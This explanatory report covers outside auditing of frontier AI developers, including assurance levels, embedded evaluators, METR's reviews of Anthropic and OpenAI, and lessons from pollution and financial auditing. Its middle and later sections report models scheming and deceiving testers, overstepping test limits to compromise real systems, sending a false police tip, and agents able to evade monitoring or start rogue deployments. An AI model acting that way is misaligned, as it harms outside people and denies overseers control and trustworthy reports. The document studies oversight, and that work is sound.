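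An auditor may be unable to publish what employees tell it in interviews. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is also working inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot get the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

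The auditors next write a draft that ties each conclusion to its evidence. Brundage and colleagues want records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work. Pressure is hardest to detect at this stage, because auditors who expect the company to object may soften their wording before it reads the draft. In financial auditing, results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

The company then reads the draft. It should be able to correct mistakes and supply missing context, but these exchanges can turn into a negotiation over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's comments and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record.

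Companies can usually redact parts of an audit report as well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This right is broad because most of what an auditor learns through special access is non-public. METR's main protection was its right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

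Transluce controls the text of its public report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. For example, it could not tell the public if it found an unreleased model deceiving its testers. This restriction is serious because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it.

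Audit findings start to go out of date after publication. The company might change a filter or give a model a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion if those conditions changed. They would review governance once or twice a year, check training runs and releases as they happened, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle in their first report. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

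### What different kinds of access reveal

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, can only send a model requests and study its responses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves too much unexamined. If a model behaves normally unless a request contains one particular phrase, an auditor could send a million requests without using that phrase.

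White-box access gives auditors the model's weights and its activations, the values it computes while handling a request. Auditors can use these to search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour, or to look for signs of the model's internal workings. They can also train the model a little further, which may reveal an ability it had not shown or how easily its refusals disappear.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documents and internal test results that explain how the company built and uses the model. They conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because a clean result after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than one reached with all of this access.

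Query access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it tests the system's actual behaviour, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum may not be enough. In late 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

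The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Studying the weights of OpenAI's models would not have shown an auditor that staff had seen no need to stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The auditor would have needed internal messages, incident records or a conversation with someone who was there.

### Four assurance levels, applied to one claim

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which specify how much evidence an auditor needs for a given degree of confidence. The audit costs are rough estimates.

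| Level | Time and cost | What it requires | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several model versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
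| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models and staff, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with hardware |
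| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

A developer may claim that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour by its own models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make before they can safely continue, including a similar one that they would detect a model reasoning about how to subvert them. Counting alarms cannot show whether such a claim is true, because a monitor that never goes off may be watching well-behaved models or missing all their dangerous behaviour.

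In a limited-assurance audit, the auditor might stage 100 incidents in which a model tries to copy secret files or switch off a security tool. If the company's monitor flags 92, the auditor knows how well it recognises those incidents in a test, but still relies on the company's claim that the monitor runs everywhere. Such an audit could have approved OpenAI's monitors without noticing that they were switched off for the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

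For moderate assurance, the auditor would also check that the company uses the same monitor it submitted for testing, inspect a sample of logs and interview the people who respond to alarms. If the company had 1,000 internal projects and ten had no monitoring, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The auditor could then truthfully report that every project in the sample had monitoring.

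With high assurance, the auditor could compare the company's total use of computing power with the amount recorded in its monitoring logs. The ten projects would show up as a discrepancy unless someone had falsified the records. Very high assurance would make falsification difficult, because the auditor could check the chips and visit data centres without warning.

Even then, the monitor might miss a kind of sabotage that nobody had thought to test for. Higher levels give auditors better evidence about what a company is doing, but they cannot supply the missing science that Cotra describes.

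In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought moderate assurance could be feasible by mid-2026. They were much less certain about the top two levels, but said 2027 was possible if large investments began soon. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closest to limited assurance, although it includes some material associated with the next level. Apollo's four-month project is closer to moderate assurance, but it covers one kind of risk and restricts conversations with staff.

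### Compliance reviews

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) focus on whether a company follows its own safety framework. They call this check a "review" because "compliance audit" usually refers to legal obligations. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the company's reputation.

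A company that wants a review has six choices to make:

- who conducts it
- what information the reviewers can use
- how they judge compliance
- what they disclose to outsiders
- how their findings affect development and releases
- when reviews take place

For each choice, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. In a light review, one firm might read a few documents each year and privately tell the board whether the company had complied. In a demanding review, several specialist firms might interview staff, test models, grade each commitment separately and publish most of their findings, and the company might promise to fix serious breaches before its next release.

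Some rules are much easier to check than others. A reviewer could confirm from the dates whether Anthropic's executives had promptly sent their decisions on risk reports to the board and the trust. It is harder to judge whether a report relied so heavily on an argument about competitors that it needed the approval of both bodies. A reviewer who saw only the final report would have little basis for disagreeing with the company, but one who could read earlier drafts and question the people who wrote them might find that the argument had mattered more than it appeared to in the final version.

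### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Gyges (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

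Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also detect a test and behave differently.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).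 Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

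OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce rejects the label "employee-like" for its access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the people an auditor most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

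Deeper access also increases the risk of dependence. Auditors who spend months in a company's office may make friends there, adopt the company's view of what is normal, or start hoping for a job. Gyges thinks METR was already too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

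Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their questions. METR's reliance on donations and its conflict-of-interest policy protect it from some financial pressure, but not from losing access.

An outside evaluator that cannot give orders can still be useful, provided it can publish unwelcome conclusions and explain what it was unable to see. METR, for example, publicly wrote in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's power, but goes too far in dismissing its value as a check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may have little effect if developers don't give the findings much weight in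 their decisions.

### Delay, trade secrets and security

Developers worry that an audit will delay a release. If a two-month audit begins when a model is ready to sell, the company must wait for the results or release the model without them. Evaluators who have followed the training from the start would have less to check at the end. Brundage and colleagues also propose automating routine checks and using independent mediators to resolve disputes about access quickly. Some delay would remain, because a serious finding is supposed to give the company a reason to stop.

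Anthropic says it cannot publish all of its safety evidence because some would help attackers and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sharing that evidence with auditors is also risky if they work for competitors too. METR (2026) divides information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies planning a merger similarly have a "clean team" read the sensitive files and keep that team out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

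Auditors are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. A successful attack on an evaluator with access to several developers could expose all of them.

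Companies can reduce this danger by making auditors work on company premises and company devices. But a developer that controls an auditor's laptop may be able to see which files the auditor opens and which tests they run. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that prevent the auditor from taking secrets out and the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried a version of this using protected areas on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

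## What have outside reviewers found, and what were they not shown?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with AI developers that the danger from current models is low, but they have often found the developers' evidence for this too weak. METR has published most of the detailed reviews, and most of those concern Anthropic, partly because Anthropic publishes risk reports that outsiders can dispute.

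### METR's review of October 2026

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intended. The argument mainly covers Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk "low". It had previously rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

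Anthropic divides its case into eight claims. Four of them carry much of the weight:

- The models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much in secret.
- The misaligned behaviour that the company already knows about is unlikely to do great harm.
- It is very unlikely that the models have a severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that the company has failed to notice.
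- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's safeguards would probably prevent it. Anthropic is less confident of this for the kind of misalignment in the previous claim.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access for METR, so they had nothing like that access. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change their conclusions.

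The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't tell how serious the examples are or whether the reviewers interpreted them fairly. The lack of redactions in the review could mislead readers, because Anthropic had already removed the examples from the public version of the report.

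### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

A reviewer can agree that a risk is low while rejecting much of the company's case for it. For example, a catastrophe might require a model capable of causing one, serious misalignment in that model, and a failure of the company's safeguards. If the company puts the chances of these at 1%, 5% and 20%, the overall risk is 0.01%. A reviewer who accepts the 1% but thinks the other two chances could each be as high as 50% would put the overall risk at up to 0.25%, which is 25 times higher but still low.

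If next year's model is much more capable and both sides raise the first figure to 50%, the company's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 12.5%. These figures are invented, but METR's position has the same structure. If a company's models are safe mainly because they are weak, the company has to show that they are safe again each time they improve.

METR's own tests show how hard it can be to establish that a model is weak. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, with ordinary programming access and a little extra information from Anthropic. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR had hoped the tasks would give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but it could not find one without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate advanced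 research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the company.

METR distinguished even more sharply between conclusion and evidence in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer choices were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it automated all of it.

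METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. That evidence was a good reason to believe in May that the model was safe, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model.

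METR also reviewed a corrected version, which it expected Anthropic to publish. In its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

### The earlier sabotage reviews

METR had accepted an Anthropic risk report more readily a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at very low but not negligible. Anthropic treated the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, and published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR's reviewers, who were able to interview employees, agreed with the company's conclusion in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

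The reviewers in October 2026 had less access than this, although the models were far more capable and the company rated the risk higher. Interviews with the people who run the monitoring might have removed some of the reviewers' doubts, or might have revealed more problems like those in the withheld examples.

Between these two reviews, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its reviewers could read five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and used METR's own measurements of the model. They accepted that the risk was very low but questioned whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed both the 11 February version and the one it received on 3 March.

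METR has also tested some safeguards directly instead of judging the company's description of them. This can reveal weaknesses that a reader of a risk report could not find. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Google and Meta have had less of this public scrutiny. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without the company's knowledge or control. The assessment covered the month to 16 March. Forkast reported that METR found the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

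The companies had to approve METR's use of non-public evidence in that report. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to reviews of single models at release, by which time staff may already have been using the model for months. No review comparable to METR's work on Anthropic is publicly known for Google DeepMind's own risk case.

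OpenAI has let METR examine narrower questions. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. METR reviewed the testing method and did not judge the company's overall risk.

A year later, METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in another pilot. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that METR had found several ways agents could in principle have avoided the monitoring. METR also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this. An outsider would have to repeat METR's exercise to confirm either the fixes or the wider monitoring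 coverage that EconoTimes reported in November.

The table compares the main METR reviews.

| Review | Question | Access and time | Finding | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 commit sabotage? | Unredacted drafts, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic published the review with its report |
| METR, March 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 commit sabotage? | Unredacted report and other material; about four weeks | Agreed, with doubts about the misalignment tests | Anthropic revised its report during the review |
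| METR, May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 automate research dangerously? | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Anthropic prepared corrections |
| METR, spring 2026 | Could agents at four companies go rogue? | Non-public evidence covering one month | Agents could start a rogue deployment | The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could use |
| METR, June 2026 | What can Mythos 5 do? | Programming access; 38 tasks | Found no upper limit on its abilities | Anthropic shared a little more evidence |
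| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Is catastrophic misalignment risk low? | Internal report only; published nine weeks after the report | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR, October 2026 | Can agents avoid OpenAI's monitoring? | Deep access to internal systems | Several flaws and incomplete coverage | OpenAI reported fixing the flaws |
| METR, November 2026 | Is the risk from automated research low? | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Anthropic redacted some evidence |

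### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), both tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, when the US center was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

The best-documented results of such tests are fixes, several of which OpenAI described in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers sent more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's account does not mention any delay to a release.

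Apollo Research, a private tester, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. Apollo's advice may not have been decisive, since Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself, but Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card.

Government testers can also cause problems. The UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The institute deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

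The institute published its own report on 4 August 2026 and, because of the finding, has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests. In October it published a further investigation alongside Anthropic's. The finding is not known to have changed any release. Because the institute could publish, the public learned about these nine runs directly from it and did not have to wait for the developer to mention them.

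### Scorecards

Scorecards cover more companies than METR or the government testers can, but they rely heavily on what companies make public. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades developers on several subjects. Grades in the 2026 edition were lowest for "existential safety", which concerns controls against the largest disasters. Anthropic, the overall leader, received a D+ in that category, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Forkast reported that the panel accused the leading companies of weakening or dropping their promises to pause, and described this as "moving goalposts".

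Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked promises more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on commitments made to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, but this partly reflects a lack of disclosure, since a company that protected its weights well and published nothing about it would have scored badly.

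A company can also improve its record by promising less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but someone who checked the company only against its current policy would find no broken promise. The safety index's panel compared the companies' new promises with the old ones and marked the companies down for the difference.

### What outsiders learned from the company

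Some of the most serious problems of 2026 became public only because Anthropic disclosed them. On 30 July, the company reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

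Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. In September it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

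Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have if it hadn't had to prepare files for METR. An outside review can therefore be useful before the reviewers have read anything. The first disclosure, in July, also shows why a company's own search is weak evidence that nothing else happened, since anyone who read it would reasonably have believed that there were only three incidents.

Outsiders also depended on Anthropic for an explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism of a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the misconfigured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

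In its September assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic published that transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of at least one case.

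Anthropic had already tightened its controls in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found mistakes in how it had isolated the models, and the models had used some of those mistakes, but it found no further damage to outside systems.

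Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

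In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate where it came from. The August search might have missed a case like this because it looked for models escaping from their test environments, and a model that already has internet access doesn't need to escape.

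*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed another long delay. The classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. The report notes that Anthropic then went back and raised its earlier rating of that risk. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but anyone who relied on the earlier rating during those months was relying on one that was too low.

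### Changes after the reviews, and evidence still hidden

METR's reviews have changed reports and monitoring more clearly than they have changed releases, partly because of when they were published. The August report covered models that existed by mid-July, but METR published its two reviews of it in October and November. Even a harsh verdict would have come after months of use. The company could still have withdrawn or restricted a model, but it would already have taken the risk.

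The reviewers with the most access have also had to omit the most from their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

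That is a legitimate reason, and METR partly made up for the redactions by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another careful reviewer might disagree.

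In the same work, METR found that July's models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. Outsiders know about the disagreement but can't see enough of the evidence to decide who is right.

Anthropic's management could get a second opinion without publishing the company's secrets by showing the same evidence to another reviewer with no connection to METR. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, but had not done so.

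## Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

Readers of METR's reviews have to trust its judgement on evidence they cannot see. That is easier when a reviewer gains nothing by pleasing the company it reviews. In most audit markets, auditors have a reason to please the company because it chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. An AI developer also controls access to its next model, which Brundage and colleagues consider another source of pressure on evaluators.

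Audits of AI hiring tools have gone wrong when vendors helped shape them. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsider Oversight* how the vendor Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions. Another vendor, HireVue, controlled the scope of its audit and announced the results through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

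### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much payment distorts audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits from factories with high potential to pollute. Most hired a private firm, which measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors apparently reported readings they hadn't taken.

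Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor.
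- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

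Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors gave nearly three-quarters of the factories readings just under the limit, which were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

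The new system made such false passes 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

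The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. They also warn that over a longer period auditors might have started colluding with the people who checked them.

### Which parts would work for AI

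Someone other than the developer could choose an AI evaluator and pay it from a common fund, even while experts disagree about how to measure the risk. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because it requires many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas only a few groups can review an AI developer's risk report. A new reviewer might also need months to understand the company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where getting to know a client is expensive.

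Spot checks are the part that depends most on an agreed measure. The engineering colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, and the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for everyone. However, Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI model can answer the same request differently each time and may have changed since the last test.

A second team could partly solve this by repeating a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model. If the first auditor reported that the model refused 95% of hacking requests and the second team got 60%, the first auditor would have to explain the difference. No similar check exists for an overall verdict that the risk of catastrophe is low, because if no catastrophe follows, the auditor may have been right or just lucky. An accuracy bonus could therefore work for narrow tests, but it would be meaningless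 for the conclusions that matter most.

The trial also depended on a regulator that could impose real penalties. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator took part from the start and approved the changes. A more honest audit of an AI developer might change little if nobody had the power to act on it.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Payment by clients has corrupted financial audits, even though financial auditors have agreed rules for measuring a company's accounts. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid about $25 million for the audits and $27 million for the consulting. Andersen would have risked both fees by rejecting the accounts. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, according to Raji and colleagues. It went bankrupt in December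 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At listed companies, the act took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to an audit committee of independent directors. It restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit with power to decide which firms could audit listed companies, inspect those firms' work and fine them.

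Inspection seems to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The evidence for rotating audit partners is weaker. One study found few benefits, though companies corrected past accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner arrived. A new partner may notice more but also knows the business less well.

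Companies still paid their own auditors under the act. It also did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of such a requirement. According to Brundage and colleagues, the oversight board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes in ways that could miss larger problems.

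AI developers could copy the audit committee rule, under which a board committee hires the auditor instead of management, without a new law. OpenAI could have its Safety and Security Committee hire the outside evaluators, and Anthropic's trust can already request an external review. Managers could not then replace a reviewer who criticised them. But the directors' own ties to the company would matter more, and at OpenAI those ties are extensive.

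### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest grades to bundles of debt that later lost much of their value. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could apparently see the problem.

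Another study compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed most where the borrower-paid agency probably had the most business to lose.

Duflo and colleagues conclude from the American experience that even a very concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. The few well-known agencies in such a market each have a lot to lose from a scandal, but that is apparently not enough. This is a warning for AI, where a handful of reviewers do most of the work and people rely heavily on their reputations.

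### How AI reviewers earn their money

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Other groups specialise; SecureBio, for example, focuses on biological risks.

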